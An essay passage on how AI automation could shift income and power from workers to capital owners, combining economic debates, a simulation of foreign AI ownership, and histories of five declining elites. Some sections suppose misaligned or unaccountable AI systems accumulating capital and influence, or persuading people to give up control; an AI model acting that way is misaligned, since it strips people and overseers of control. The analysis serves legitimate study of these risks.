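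### Whether capital would grow without limit

The economist Brian Albrecht replied to Trammell and Patel within weeks in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He accepts that AI may make it easier to replace workers with machines and may raise the owners' share, but he doubts that this share would reach 100 per cent. That could happen if machines replaced people perfectly at everything. Otherwise, capital would have to keep growing without limit while workers still earned something. Most of his reply is about this second possibility.

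Investors build another machine only if it earns enough to cover its loss of value and compensate them for waiting. Fast technological progress raises this required return, because next year's chip makes this year's chip worth less. Albrecht considers a loss of 30 per cent a year plausible for advanced AI hardware. If investors also want 3 per cent a year for waiting, each new machine must return more than 33 per cent a year, however many machines already exist. If the return drops below that level, the stock of machines stops growing, perhaps with owners receiving 70 or 80 per cent of income and workers the rest.

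His objection applies even to the mild example above. Suppose σ is 2, capital is initially worth three years of output, and machines lose only 5 per cent of their value each year. If savers require a 3 per cent return for waiting, capital must earn 8 per cent before depreciation to justify further saving. Accumulation then stops once capital per worker has roughly tripled, with the owners' share at about 46 per cent. The hundredfold increase would require better technology as well as more saving.

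Albrecht is less convincing about perfect replacement, which he discusses only briefly. He calls an economy where labour contributes nothing a knife-edge, because people would have to lose their comparative advantage in every task. But Duvenaud's point about transaction costs suggests it would be enough for employing people to cost more than their work is worth.

The two sides also disagree about taxes. Trammell and Patel want a high, progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries. Albrecht answers that savers who earn too little after tax will spend their money instead, so firms will have less equipment and wages will fall. Coordination can stop capital from moving abroad, but it can't make people save. Trammell and Patel concede that the tax would slow growth but think it is worth doing anyway.

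The tax's effect on workers depends on when it begins. While most people still live from wages, Albrecht is right that the tax could hurt the people it is supposed to help. After full automation, wages would already be near zero, so the tax could hardly lower them, but it would slow the growth of the wealth that funds everyone's payments. In an addition to their essay, Trammell and Patel note that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving or investment. But they don't think it would stop the ownership of capital from becoming ever more concentrated.

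Capital would also get harder to tax as it grew faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country would take about a decade to hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. At 100 per cent, it would take less than a year. Since robots would need no skilled local workforce, investors could build the new factories almost anywhere.

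### Who would have enough to live on

An economy without wages could support everyone comfortably if everyone owned a reasonable part of it. But according to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that people who had saved little when their jobs disappeared would be unable to support themselves afterwards.

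Homeowners would be better off, but perhaps not by much. The poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in housing. Trammell and Patel argue that an ordinary house is almost the worst asset to hold during an automation boom, because it produces neither computers nor energy and very rich buyers won't want it. Much of the price of a city house comes from being near other people, which matters less when nobody commutes. This argument is only about the owner's share of wealth, since she could still live in the house without paying rent.

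Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital paid equally well, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. Trammell and Patel suggest a figure nearer 0.95, because the assets that would gain most belong to fewer people. The highest national Gini on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

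Inequality could keep rising if the rich went on saving more and earning higher returns, partly because some of the fastest-growing firms accept money only from large private investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital had risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent when Trammell and Patel wrote their essay. AI might reverse this by helping small savers pool their money, though Trammell and Patel doubt that it would close the gap completely.

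A worker who gambles away her savings can earn more next month, but if a family living only from ownership spends its capital, neither it nor its descendants will have wages to rebuild it. Trammell and Patel therefore raise the possibility of a legal limit on how fast people may spend their assets. A person under such a limit would have a secure income but much less control over what she formally owned, and might struggle to use it to influence anything.

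The same problem exists between countries. Poor countries have been catching up partly by giving underused workers imported equipment and better methods. If machines can do the work anywhere, poor countries lose that advantage, and countries' relative incomes stay roughly in line with the capital per person they start with. Natural resources would help some poor countries, but resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own many of those in developing countries.

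### When the owner lives abroad

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Leonard Wossnig, 2026) examines how a country might lose its capital while its people continue to work. The simulation has 2,000 households, a government, a business sector and a foreign company that owns the AI. Over 600 periods, machines take over about 95 per cent of routine tasks and 99 per cent of cognitive ones. The foreign company charges more than its service costs to provide and keeps a quarter of the value added in cognitive work, a surplus of about 13 per cent of national output. This surplus leaves the country as a licence fee, which local firms deduct from their profits, so the country collects almost no corporate tax on it.

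If the country does not tax the fee, the foreign company uses the money to buy local assets and ends up with about 70 per cent of the capital stock. Nobody has to seize anything. Wossnig compared several taxes:

| Policy | Revenue from capital, share of output | Foreign-owned share of capital at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on the AI surplus | 0.0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
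| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

The robot tax does little because competition has already reduced the profit on robots, and the lasting surplus comes from the AI model, which somebody else owns. This ranking stayed the same when Wossnig varied the company's markup from 10 to 40 per cent. The 70 per cent figure is much less secure because it assumes that the company spends all its surplus on assets inside the country. If the company instead takes all its surplus home as goods, it owns none of the capital, but the country invests less and its output is 25 to 30 per cent lower. If the surplus rises with automation, foreign ownership reaches 82 to 99 per cent.

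The simulation also values shares at the cost of the underlying capital. A foreign buyer on that scale would surely drive up share prices, so local sellers would probably get more for their assets than the sellers in Wossnig's simulation do. And the surplus is a forecast, since the leading AI companies were still losing money when he wrote.

When the AI's owners live in the country, ownership does not gradually move abroad, but the Gini coefficient for household wealth ends at about 0.60, compared with 0.54 when the owner is foreign. The foreign-owner figure is lower because the richest party lives abroad and is not counted, so it is misleading as a measure of who has influence. Citizens can also tax the wealth of domestic owners, an option that the importing country lacks.

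Neither version describes full automation. In Wossnig's model, AI and robots still need some human labour, so workers receive about 40 per cent of income even when automation creates no new tasks for them. A country could therefore lose most of its capital long before its people lost their wages.

### Growing richer while losing share

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson expects the income that workers lose to go to the human owners of capital. If AI systems earned wages, he thinks competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, because companies can quickly build more computers. If their pay stayed high, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to people. He sees no competitive reason for AI to own capital, since a human investor can tell an AI to make as much money as possible and then leave it alone.

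That last step requires an AI that can be trusted to act without supervision. Davidson acknowledges that people could lose economic influence if somewhat misaligned systems made more and more decisions about production and spending on their behalf. The accounts would still be in people's names, but the AI would determine how the money was used.

Owners would also have to keep up with whoever was growing fastest. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers the hypothesis that whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much. For example, if the AI invests in chip factories, people can have their own AI do the same. The hypothesis concerns flexible influence, which its holders can use for whatever they later decide they want.

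Christiano assumes this for the sake of argument and lists ways it could fail. People may care less about the distant future than the AI does, and so invest less in it. He thought this difference would give the AI a one-time advantage, but Wei Dai, a commenter, answered that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the future's potential value. Dai also argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than a rival that makes none, and that copying may not help where timing is decisive. Christiano added that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

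A small difference in growth is enough to matter. Suppose people direct 95 per cent of all capital, and AI systems that answer to nobody direct the other 5 per cent. Both earn 20 per cent a year with continuous compounding. The AI systems reinvest everything, while people spend a quarter of their return, so their wealth grows by 15 per cent. The two sides are equal when

95 × e<sup>0.15t</sup> = 5 × e<sup>0.20t</sup>

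which gives t = ln 19 ÷ 0.05, or about 59 years. By then human wealth has grown nearly 7,000-fold. After another 59 years people direct only 5 per cent of all capital, although they are about 47 million times as rich as when they started.

This is relative disempowerment, and it may do people no material harm for goods that machines can make in any quantity. But if the price of land rises in line with total wealth, people's wealth will buy only about half as much land after 59 years as it did at the start, and about a twentieth as much after 118 years. If food or housing depends on land that AI systems also compete for, people's loss becomes absolute as well as relative, despite the 47-million-fold gain.

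But the decline depends on people spending a constant fraction of their wealth. If they keep spending the initial amount each year instead, their share never falls below about 93 per cent, because that amount soon becomes trivial beside their returns. People could therefore live very well and keep nearly all their influence if they stopped raising their spending as they got richer, which few rich people or governments have managed. The arithmetic is the same if the fast-growing 5 per cent belongs to a thousand human owners.

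Differences in returns are harder to make up for by saving more. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares today's rich with landowners, whom industrialists overtook because factories earned higher returns than land and could expand much further. The essay predicts that AI will also create new forms of capital, and today's owners might hold little of the kinds that grow fastest.

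### Whether the stronger side would keep a promise

In all these calculations, owners keep their assets until they choose to spend or sell them. In reality, owners depend on whoever enforces property law to keep them.

Acemoglu and Robinson's work on democratisation explains why such dependence is dangerous. They argue that elites extended the vote, when they could have bought off discontented people more cheaply, because the threat of revolution comes and goes. While workers are organised and angry, the elite will promise them money, but nothing stops it from taking the money back once the crisis has passed. Workers know this in advance, so they don't believe the promise. The vote solves this commitment problem by giving them a say over taxes even when they can no longer threaten anyone, at least if the elite cannot easily take back the vote as well.

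Suppose a ruler has an income of 100, a general strike would cost him 60, and revolt is hopeless. He will concede at most 60 to prevent the strike, since above that he would be better off letting it happen. After automation, the same strike costs him 2, so he will concede at most 2. If he promised 60 before automation, he can now cut the payment to 2 and be 58 better off. Even if his citizens are as united as ever and his income has multiplied, they can force him to pay only a much smaller share of it than before.

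The example gives the most the ruler would pay out of self-interest alone. A ruler who cares about his people might pay much more. Whether revolt is hopeless also depends partly on whether soldiers would obey him. But people who rely on his generosity have lost their leverage, so they can't make the payments continue when he dies or changes his mind.

Trammell and Patel report a similar argument about democracy as a whole. In the version they attribute to Acemoglu and Robinson, industry gave many workers economic power and made it easy for them to organise, and democracy followed. Others infer that if workers lost their economic power, they would lose their political power too. Trammell and Patel reply that people can also have real power by being "sufficient for destruction". Many people might still be able to do great damage after nobody needed their work, and AI could increase their number,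 for example by making biological weapons easier to produce. They hope societies could deliberately spread enough power for people to demand a say without being able to ruin everyone else.

Such power would raise the ruler's ceiling again, but it would be a poor replacement for the strike. A strike usually needs many people to agree, and they can call it off, whereas one person can release a virus. A government facing thousands of citizens with that ability would have a strong reason to watch them all closely, and might prefer disarming them to bargaining.

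Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become easier if democracy survived. Governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than pay. So voting could give people a great deal of protection after automation, provided that the government still had to follow the results.

Guive Assadi gives owners a reason for optimism that does not depend on the vote. The other American states could amend the constitution and take everything in Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion, and they could easily win a war over it. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi says he thinks they refrain mainly because the seizure would make every other owner afraid of being next, with disastrous economic effects. He expects AI systems that own property to be cautious for the same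 reason. In a 2026 AXRP podcast interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says AI systems would leave people alone even if they were not useful and were pure rentiers, who live entirely from what they own, because taking their property would damage capital markets that the AI systems also depend on.

Assadi's argument is strongest where any owner could plausibly be the next victim. If Alaska were expropriated, a resident of Oregon might reasonably fear the same would happen to her. But if AI systems took property only from humans, other AI systems might conclude that their own property was safe. The argument also depends on the stronger side valuing other owners' confidence, and a single ruler who controlled most of the machines might have little use for it.

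Others expect property rights to last because AI developers will tell their systems to obey the law. One commenter on the LessWrong post *On Owning Galaxies* guesses that the instructions for very advanced AI will still resemble those for a good remote worker, including a ban on breaking national law. Such a ban would stop an AI from stealing the retired woman's savings, but a legislature could still tax them away, and an obedient AI would collect the tax.

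People also need different things from property law. The retired woman wants private wealth to be hard for the state to take, but taxes on owners would pay for almost everything the quarter of Americans with no wealth had, so they need the state to be able to take it. Both depend on people keeping enough political influence to make the state tax the largest fortunes and spare modest savings.

### What American labour data show so far

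Official figures suggest that American workers' share of income has reached a record low. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) put it at 53.8 per cent of output for the last quarter of 2025, the lowest on record at the time. The next quarter's figure was 53.7 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Quartz, 2026). BLS also reported that hourly pay after inflation was 0.1 per cent lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

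None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. Owners' share of income can also grow because house prices rise or firms face less competition, and Wossnig cites research by Matthew Rognlie that attributes much of the earlier rise in capital's share to housing and markups. There is also little sign that productivity growth has departed from its long-run trend. Quartz reported growth of 2.1 per cent a year since late 2019, the same as the average since 1947. The quarterly figures also change a good deal after publication. BLS first estimated that labour costs per unit of output rose at an annual rate of 4.6 per cent in late 2025, and later revised the estimate to 2.1 per cent.

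To attribute the fall in labour's share to AI, researchers would have to show that the share fell most in the industries, firms and months where AI took over work. Even then, they would not know whether the workers who lost income had any capital to live on.

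## Five elites that lost some powers and kept others

Property owners have been less secure in history than in economic models, which include nobody who could take their property away. British aristocrats, Japanese samurai, Indian princes, Mughal emperors and French nobles all lost some kinds of influence while keeping others, and several came to live on payments that a stronger party could stop. The samurai lost their stipends three years after they lost their monopoly on arms, but many British aristocrats are still rich more than a century after the House of Lords lost its veto.

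### The British aristocracy, 1832 to 2026

In the 1870s about 7,500 families owned four-fifths of the land in the British Isles, according to a review in The New York Review of Books of David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990). These families also ran the counties as magistrates and filled the House of Lords. The Reform Act of 1832 had abolished dozens of small boroughs where landowners had in effect chosen the MPs, and had given more middle-class men the vote. Yet the nobility and gentry still made up 394 of the 652 members of the House of Commons in 1880. They had lost formal political influence but kept most of their effective influence, partly because landlords could see how their tenants voted before the secret ballot was introduced in 1872.

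Cannadine follows the decline of Britain's landed families through wealth, power and status. From the late 1870s, North American railways brought cheap prairie wheat to Britain, and land values collapsed. About ten years later, elected county councils replaced the magistrates in local government. In 1909 David Lloyd George, the Liberal chancellor, proposed taxing land and large incomes to pay for warships and old-age pensions. The Lords rejected his budget, and the Parliament Act of 1911 then took away their power to block most bills, though they could still delay them. Between the wars, according to The New York Review of Books, barely a tenth of MPs came from landed families. These families still got ceremonial posts as mayors, colonial governors and university chancellors, and the first four chairmen of the BBC's governors were peers.

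The historian Lawrence Stone reviewed the same book in the London Review of Books. He admired it but complained that it had almost no statistics. It contains thousands of figures, but nearly all are about individuals, and Cannadine did not adjust them for inflation. He mentions that four-fifths of the aristocrats who served in the First World War came home, but only after long lists of the dead that suggest a whole generation was killed. How much land the families owned at the start is also uncertain. Stone thought it was about 75 per cent of England and Wales, while the other review gives 56 per cent of England.

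Bond and Morton's *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (2024) uses probate records, which give the value of what a person left at death, instead of anecdotes. It draws on records for 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died in those years, with the sums converted to 2018 prices. The average peer left nearly £12 million, and the median peer was a millionaire in every decade. Peers' fortunes survived the agricultural depression that Cannadine blames for their decline, and began to shrink only among peers who took their titles after about 1922. The decline then roughly matched that of the richest 1 per cent of Britons, whose share of national wealth fell from about 70 per cent in 1900 to under 20 per cent in the early 1980s. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, an article on this research, puts the average at over £20 million early in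 the twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis.

These averages could also be too high, because some of the missing peers probably left too little to need probate, or too low, because they exclude wealth hidden in trusts. Bond and Morton found no link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland, but their figures leave out land held in family settlements, the legal arrangements that kept estates together from one heir to the next. Most of the land was held this way. They answer that the income from it would have ended up in the heirs' personal fortunes, which is reasonable but makes the test weak.

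The peerage stayed rich partly by admitting wealthy businessmen. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) found that businessmen with new titles were much richer than the old landed peers, and that the newcomers' wealth hid the landed peers' decline between the wars.

The disputed dates matter because they determine whether peers lost their wealth or their political power first. In Cannadine's account, land lost its value first, and political power declined with it. If Bond and Morton are right, most peers were still very rich when they lost control of Parliament, and they later lost much of their money to taxes they could no longer block. The top rate of inheritance tax rose from 8 per cent in 1894 to 20 per cent in 1910, 40 per cent in 1920 and 80 per cent by 1950. Average fortunes fell by nearly £10 million among peers who inherited once the 40 per cent rate applied. But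 rich industrialists who had never sat in the Lords lost wealth too, and two world wars had left governments badly in need of revenue, so the Parliament Act was at most one cause among several of the peers' losses.

The decline stopped for the richest families. Stone thought profitable farming, clever tax lawyers and paying visitors had rescued them since 1960. He described a Duke of Buccleuch who still divided his year between three great country seats and a London house, much as his ancestors had, but with far fewer servants and no political influence. Stone probably overstated the loss of influence. In a note to the 2022 paper, Bond and Morton suggest that great wealth and old status would still give peers some influence after they lost direct control.

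Their last formal power, the right to sit in the House of Lords, ended only on 29 April 2026. Parliament had removed most hereditary peers from the Lords in 1999 but let up to 92 stay. The House of Lords Library counted 85 in March 2026, all of them men. The government gave 29 of them life peerages after the opposition and the independent crossbenchers said they relied on these members' experience. A third of the last hereditary peers could stay in Parliament, 115 years after the Lords lost their veto, because other politicians still found them useful.

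### The samurai, 1868 to 1877

The samurai were a hereditary class of warriors and officials, about 5 per cent of Japan's population, who lived on stipends paid in rice. Men from four southwestern domains, most of them samurai, overthrew the shogun's government in 1868 and then dismantled their own class. They did this gradually, as Sakeda and Akita describe in *The Samurai Disestablished*. The new government let commoners take family names in 1870, let samurai go without their swords in 1871 and let them farm and trade in 1872. In 1873 it created a conscript army, which ended the samurai's monopoly on arms.

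The abolition of the domains had made the national treasury responsible for every stipend, as the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend (25Yen)* explains. Stipends took between a quarter and a third of government spending in the 1870s. In December 1873 the government offered samurai with small stipends a payment worth six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds. It extended the offer to the rest in 1874, and 94,656 samurai had accepted by 1876. That year the government banned the carrying of swords and forced everyone who still had a stipend to exchange it for bonds.

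*The Samurai Bond* (Basco and Tang, 2023) values the 1876 bonds at 174 million yen. Interest on them gave the poorest samurai almost as much as their old stipends, but men with the largest stipends lost three-quarters of their income. The annual cost to the state fell from 34.6 million yen before 1868 to 12.8 million. Riots followed, and in 1877 thousands of samurai rebelled under Saigō Takamori, who had helped lead the revolution of 1868. The conscript army defeated them in about eight months, with help from former samurai whom the government had recruited as police.

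So the government ended the samurai's military role first and their stipends three years later, when it could win a war against them. More surprisingly, it honoured the bonds, redeeming the last of them in 1906, although the samurai had been unable to force it to pay since 1877. Inflation just after the exchange reduced the bonds' value, and Basco and Tang suggest it may have made holders doubt that the government would pay at all.

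One likely reason the government paid is that other people had come to depend on the bonds. Chartered banks could use them as capital, and the number of these banks rose from 6 in 1876 to 153 in 1879. Samurai and former lords supplied 76 per cent of the banks' capital. A default would have ruined the new banks along with the samurai, at a time when the government needed both banks and credit.

The samurai's education also kept its value. Abei Iwane, a former official of a defeated domain, wrote furiously to his governor in 1874 because local officials would not let him give up his stipend. He thought unearned income robbed other people of their labour and discouraged its recipients from finding new ways to live. Voters later elected him to Japan's first parliament, where he became vice-president of the lower house. But only 10 to 20 per cent of local samurai were willing to give up their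 stipends, and many of the others had good reason to hesitate. In 1882 an inspector reported that most former samurai in Ishikawa prefecture did no work and increasingly faced hunger and cold.

### India's princes, 1947 to 1971

When Britain left India in 1947, hereditary princes ruled more than 550 states that held about a quarter of the subcontinent's people. Most first handed over only defence, foreign affairs and communications to the new Indian government, but by 1949 almost all had given up the rest. Few had armies that could have resisted for long. Hyderabad, one of the largest and richest states, refused to join until Indian troops occupied it in five days in September 1948.

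In return, the princes kept their titles, private property and various privileges, and received annual payments called privy purses. Article 291 of the Indian constitution guaranteed these payments and exempted them from income tax. They cost about 58 million rupees a year at first. Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister responsible for the settlements, told the Constituent Assembly in October 1949 that India was paying the purses in return for the princes' surrender of their powers, and that this was a small price for a bloodless revolution.

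Once the princes had surrendered their states, India had nothing more to gain by paying them, which is a clear example of the commitment problem. The guarantee of their privy purses still lasted nearly 22 years. During that time, some princes used their local prestige to win votes. Gayatri Devi of Jaipur ran against the governing Congress party in 1962 and won a seat in parliament by an enormous majority. In 1967 Congress resolved to abolish the purses.

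India took four years to abolish the princes' purses and privileges. In September 1970 a constitutional amendment passed the lower house but failed in the upper house, where the vote of 149 to 75 was a fraction of a vote short of two-thirds. The president then withdrew recognition from all the princes by executive order, but in December the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do this. Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, called an early election, and her party won 352 of 518 seats. Parliament amended the constitution in December 1971. The official statement of reasons described the purses and privileges as "unrelated to any current functions and social purposes".

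A constitution and an independent court therefore protected the princes against a hostile government only until that government could change the constitution. Congress had promised voters greater equality, and the princes were an easy target and a political nuisance. Money was probably a lesser motive, since the purses had fallen to about 48 million rupees a year, well under 1 per cent of central government spending.

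The princes were easy to single out because nobody else held a privy purse. Parliament could cancel the purses without alarming anyone who had lent money to India. In Japan, merchants and banks could also own a samurai's bond, so a default would have alarmed every creditor of the state. This fits Guive Assadi's argument that a state leaves one owner alone for fear of alarming the rest, and it also shows that the protection doesn't cover an asset only one group holds. The princes' private palaces and investments were much safer, though still subject to the taxes and land laws that other rich Indians faced. Several families turned palaces into hotels, and members of former ruling families have sat in Indian cabinets this decade.

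Like the princes' purses, the retired woman's pension is a claim on the state that depends on law. But millions of voters have a pension or expect one, whereas fewer than three hundred princes were receiving purses by the end. A universal payment after automation would have the same advantage as the pension, as long as votes still decided what governments did.

### The Mughal emperors, 1765 to 1858

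The elected government that took the princes' power had made them a promise in its constitution, but the Mughal emperors had only a trading company's promise. They had ruled most of the subcontinent in the late seventeenth century, but by the 1760s their provincial governors acted as independent rulers and sent them little revenue. The East India Company, a British firm with its own army, defeated the emperor Shah Alam II and his allies at Buxar in 1764. In the Treaty of Allahabad the next year, he gave the Company the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa in exchange for 2.6 million rupees a year.

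The Company stopped paying in the early 1770s, after he left its protection and returned to Delhi with help from its rivals, the Marathas. He could not make it resume the payments. In 1788 an Afghan chief seized the palace and blinded him. When the Company captured Delhi in 1803, it took over protecting him and gave him a pension, which later rose to about 1.2 million rupees a year. The emperors governed little beyond the palace walls.

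Yet the Company went on issuing coins in Shah Alam's name until 1835, nearly thirty years after his death, and for decades its officials presented the emperor with ceremonial gifts, as his subjects would. Many Indians still saw him as the source of lawful authority, so governing in his name was convenient. As its hold on India strengthened, the Company gave up these courtesies one by one. By 1856 it had decided that the family would lose the royal title and leave the palace when the reigning emperor died.

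The Mughal emperor Bahadur Shah II still had some influence through his title. In May 1857, Indian soldiers of the East India Company's army mutinied, rode to Delhi and made him, at 81, the head of their rebellion. He had no army, but his name could unite Hindu and Muslim regiments and make their revolt look lawful. He never really controlled them. The British retook the city in September, and a British officer shot two of his sons and a grandson. A military court convicted Bahadur Shah in 1858, and the government exiled him to Burma, where he died in 1862.

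The Mughal emperors kept their title for more than ninety years after losing the revenues of Bengal. The title gave them a kind of epistemic influence, since it affected what millions of people believed about who had the right to rule. But it could change events only when somebody else supplied the soldiers, and it was safe only while it helped the East India Company more than the Company's enemies. People could end up in a similar position if they keep their parliaments and ceremonies while AI governs. Those institutions and rituals might last for generations, but their survival would not prove that people still had any power.

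### The French nobility before 1789

The Company tolerated the emperor's title because it found the title useful. Alexis de Tocqueville, in *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), asked what happens to privileges once they benefit only their holders. In his account, medieval French lords collected dues from peasants but also kept order, judged disputes and helped the poor. From the seventeenth century, royal officials called intendants took over running the provinces. The lords kept their dues, hunting rights and exemption from the taille, the main direct tax. Peasants, many of whom now owned land, still paid the lords but got little in return.

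Tocqueville based his argument mainly on a comparison of France with Germany and England. In much of Germany, lords still had serfs and demanded more from them than French lords did from their peasants. But the German lords also governed, and the revolution broke out in France, where the burden was lighter. In England, the aristocrats ran their counties and paid taxes. He concluded that destroying some of France's medieval institutions had made the rest a hundred times more hateful.

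He also blamed the nobles for accepting the bargain. In the late Middle Ages, they had let the crown tax commoners without anyone's consent as long as it exempted them. This saved them money, but it gave later kings less need to summon the Estates-General, the national assembly where nobles could have bargained. It did not meet between 1614 and 1789. The nobles had in effect given up political influence to protect their economic position, and this worked for well over a century.

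The nobles' privileges ended quickly. In July 1789 peasants in many parts of France attacked manor houses and burned the records of what they owed. On the night of 4 August, nobles in the National Assembly themselves proposed giving up their privileges. The Assembly at first required peasants to buy their way out of many of the dues, but many refused to pay. The Assembly abolished hereditary titles in 1790, and in July 1793 its successor, the Convention, cancelled the remaining dues without compensation.

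Tocqueville's explanation is persuasive but hard to test. Nobles still held most ministries, bishoprics and army commissions, and an ordinance of 1781 reserved most new commissions for men whose families had been noble for four generations. They also paid some direct taxes. The state was nearly bankrupt and the harvest of 1788 had been terrible, so peasants might well have rebelled whatever they thought of their lords. And if useless privileges cause hatred, the hatred took a very long time to have any effect, becoming dangerous when the monarchy could no longer protect the nobles from it.

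As with the samurai and the princes, ordinary property was the safest thing to own. Most noble families stayed in France and kept at least some of their land, although the revolutionary courts executed more than a thousand nobles and the state confiscated the estates of many who fled abroad. In 1825, under the restored monarchy, parliament voted up to a billion francs to compensate former owners of confiscated estates.

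People who lived on payments after full automation would also receive an income without doing anything for it. No peasants would be working to support them, so the French case is a poor guide to who would resent them. David Duvenaud suggested in his interview with Wiblin that a government or machine economy might come to see a family living in luxury on an acre of land as criminally decadent, because the same land and energy could run millions of more deserving virtual beings. The resentment Tocqueville described would then come from that government or machine economy instead of from peasants, though there is no evidence yet that either would take this view.

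### What the aristocracy's fate implies

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* treats the landed aristocracy as a warning to anyone who expects to stay in charge by owning capital. When the Industrial Revolution began, landowners controlled the main form of capital and the political system. They were also well placed to make the huge investments that factories, railways and canals needed. They still became a minor force within one or two centuries.

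The essay argues that investing in everything would not have saved them. Much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders could not easily buy into, and a successful factory owner could pay for expansion from profits without selling shares. Those who did invest often had little control over the managers, who knew far more about the business. This gap in knowledge would widen with AI running the companies.

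There is also an argument from dilution. Suppose that in each round of growth, the existing owners as a group keep 99 per cent of their share of the economy and newcomers take the rest. After n rounds, the original owners hold

0.99<sup>n</sup>

of the total, which is about half after 69 rounds. If they keep only 50 per cent each time, which the essay thinks closer to the truth, they hold less than 1 per cent after seven. Faster growth shortens each round. The calculation assumes that whatever newcomers gain never comes back to the old owners through marriage, investment or tax.

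Bond and Morton's records fit this badly. Britain had been industrialising for about a century when the first peers in them died, and peers' average wealth showed no clear decline for another sixty years, even relative to income per person. New peers from business raised that average, so it may well have hidden a decline among the old families. But the sharpest break came after 1918, when taxes rose, and it affected industrialists' fortunes as well. Competition from new kinds of capital seems to have mattered less than the essay suggests.

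Some of the essay's readers drew the opposite lesson from the same history. One wrote that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average, so the example favours owners. Duvenaud told Wiblin that, as far as he understood, the English aristocrats ended up a little poorer in absolute terms. Average estates at probate did fall, from over £20 million to nearly £15 million, but they were still large. The essay accepts that being a minor rich person with modern medicine is probably better than being a powerful lord several centuries ago. But its claim is about influence, so the Duke of Buccleuch's comfortable life doesn't contradict it.

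Other readers replied that British peers are the nobles who survived. When England and Scotland united in 1707, there were 168 English peers and 154 Scottish ones. Most of Europe's nobles belonged to far larger groups, perhaps 7 or 8 per cent of the population in Spain and more in Poland, and few of their descendants can live on rents. French royalty, the Ottoman dynasty and the Qing emperors did even worse. An average for Britain's small peerage is weak evidence of what happened to ordinary landed families elsewhere.

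The best objection to the analogy is that industrialists worked for themselves and kept the wealth they created, whereas AI that reliably served its owners would create wealth for them. One reader compared this to an industrial revolution in which aristocrats with a given share of the capital also had the same share of all industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Those aristocrats would surely have kept their position. This objection answers the essay only if the AI is aligned with its owners, and it offers nothing to people who own no AI.

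The five cases are mixed on whether elites give way only to violence. A commenter on Tom Davidson's critique made that claim about English kings. French nobles gave up their dues while manor houses burned, and the samurai lost a war. British peers gave way in 1911 to a legal threat, after the king agreed to create enough new Liberal peers to outvote them. Most Indian princes signed without a fight, although they knew the other side had the larger army.

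The same commenter thought persuasion had also played a part. Most of the best writers were commoners, and the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because no equally witty author took its side. If AI wrote most of what people read, it might similarly persuade them to give up power. But the commenter doubted this, since even a small share of AI resources could produce equally engaging writing in favour of people keeping control. Another participant gave a reason closer to Tocqueville's. Medieval lords had accepted a king because his court settled their quarrels, and once kings gathered real power for themselves, that justification disappeared.

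Together, the cases support a modest version of the essay's warning. Elites who stopped ruling often kept ordinary forms of wealth for generations, but this wealth did not give them back control of the state. Payments and privileges reserved for a particular group ended when a stronger party wanted to end them. We can't tell from this history whether losing power in comfort is bad at all, because that is a moral question.

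### What these elites had that people might lack

Historians know these cases because the elites were so powerful before their decline. A fairer sample would include groups that lost one power so quietly that nobody wrote about it, and others that a conqueror wiped out within a year. It is easy to find a pattern in five cases picked after the fact, and ordinary property may look safe only because of which cases were picked. The Russian nobility, by contrast, lost its land along with its titles within weeks of the October Revolution in 1917.

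All five elites could also still do things that other people wanted. Samurai became police officers, officials and members of parliament. British peers sat on company boards, where their names reassured investors. They could also marry into the new elite. Eight leading families married into the Barings, a banking dynasty, and a tenth of aristocrats' brides between 1870 and 1914 were American. Under full automation, people could offer each other company and marriage, but whoever controlled the economy could get anything else more cheaply from machines.

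The winners were also human. They needed food, homes and courts, and they wanted to leave money to their children, so laws that protected a factory owner's inheritance also protected a duke's. Much of this would still be true if a small group of people owned all the AI. AI systems that controlled property themselves would have no reason to want titles, and they might need quite different laws.

Ordinary people would have one advantage over these elites. The nobles and princes were small minorities who had lived off everyone else, and a great many people were glad to see them lose power. A population supported by machines would include almost everyone, and fewer people would have an old grievance against it.

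| Elite | What it lost first | What it kept | How long that lasted | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British aristocracy | Its majority in the Commons after 1880; the Lords' veto in 1911 | Wealth, titles, seats in the Lords | Seats until 2026; many families are still rich | Peers owned the same kinds of assets as other rich people and admitted newcomers; later taxes hit all the rich |
| Samurai | Monopoly of arms, 1873 | Stipends, then bonds | Stipends until 1876; bonds until 1906 | Stipends were a burden on the state; the new banks depended on the bonds |
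| India's princes | Rule over their states, 1947 to 1949 | Privy purses, titles, private property | Purses and titles until 1971; much private property to the present | Only princes held purses, and their opponents won enough seats to amend the constitution |
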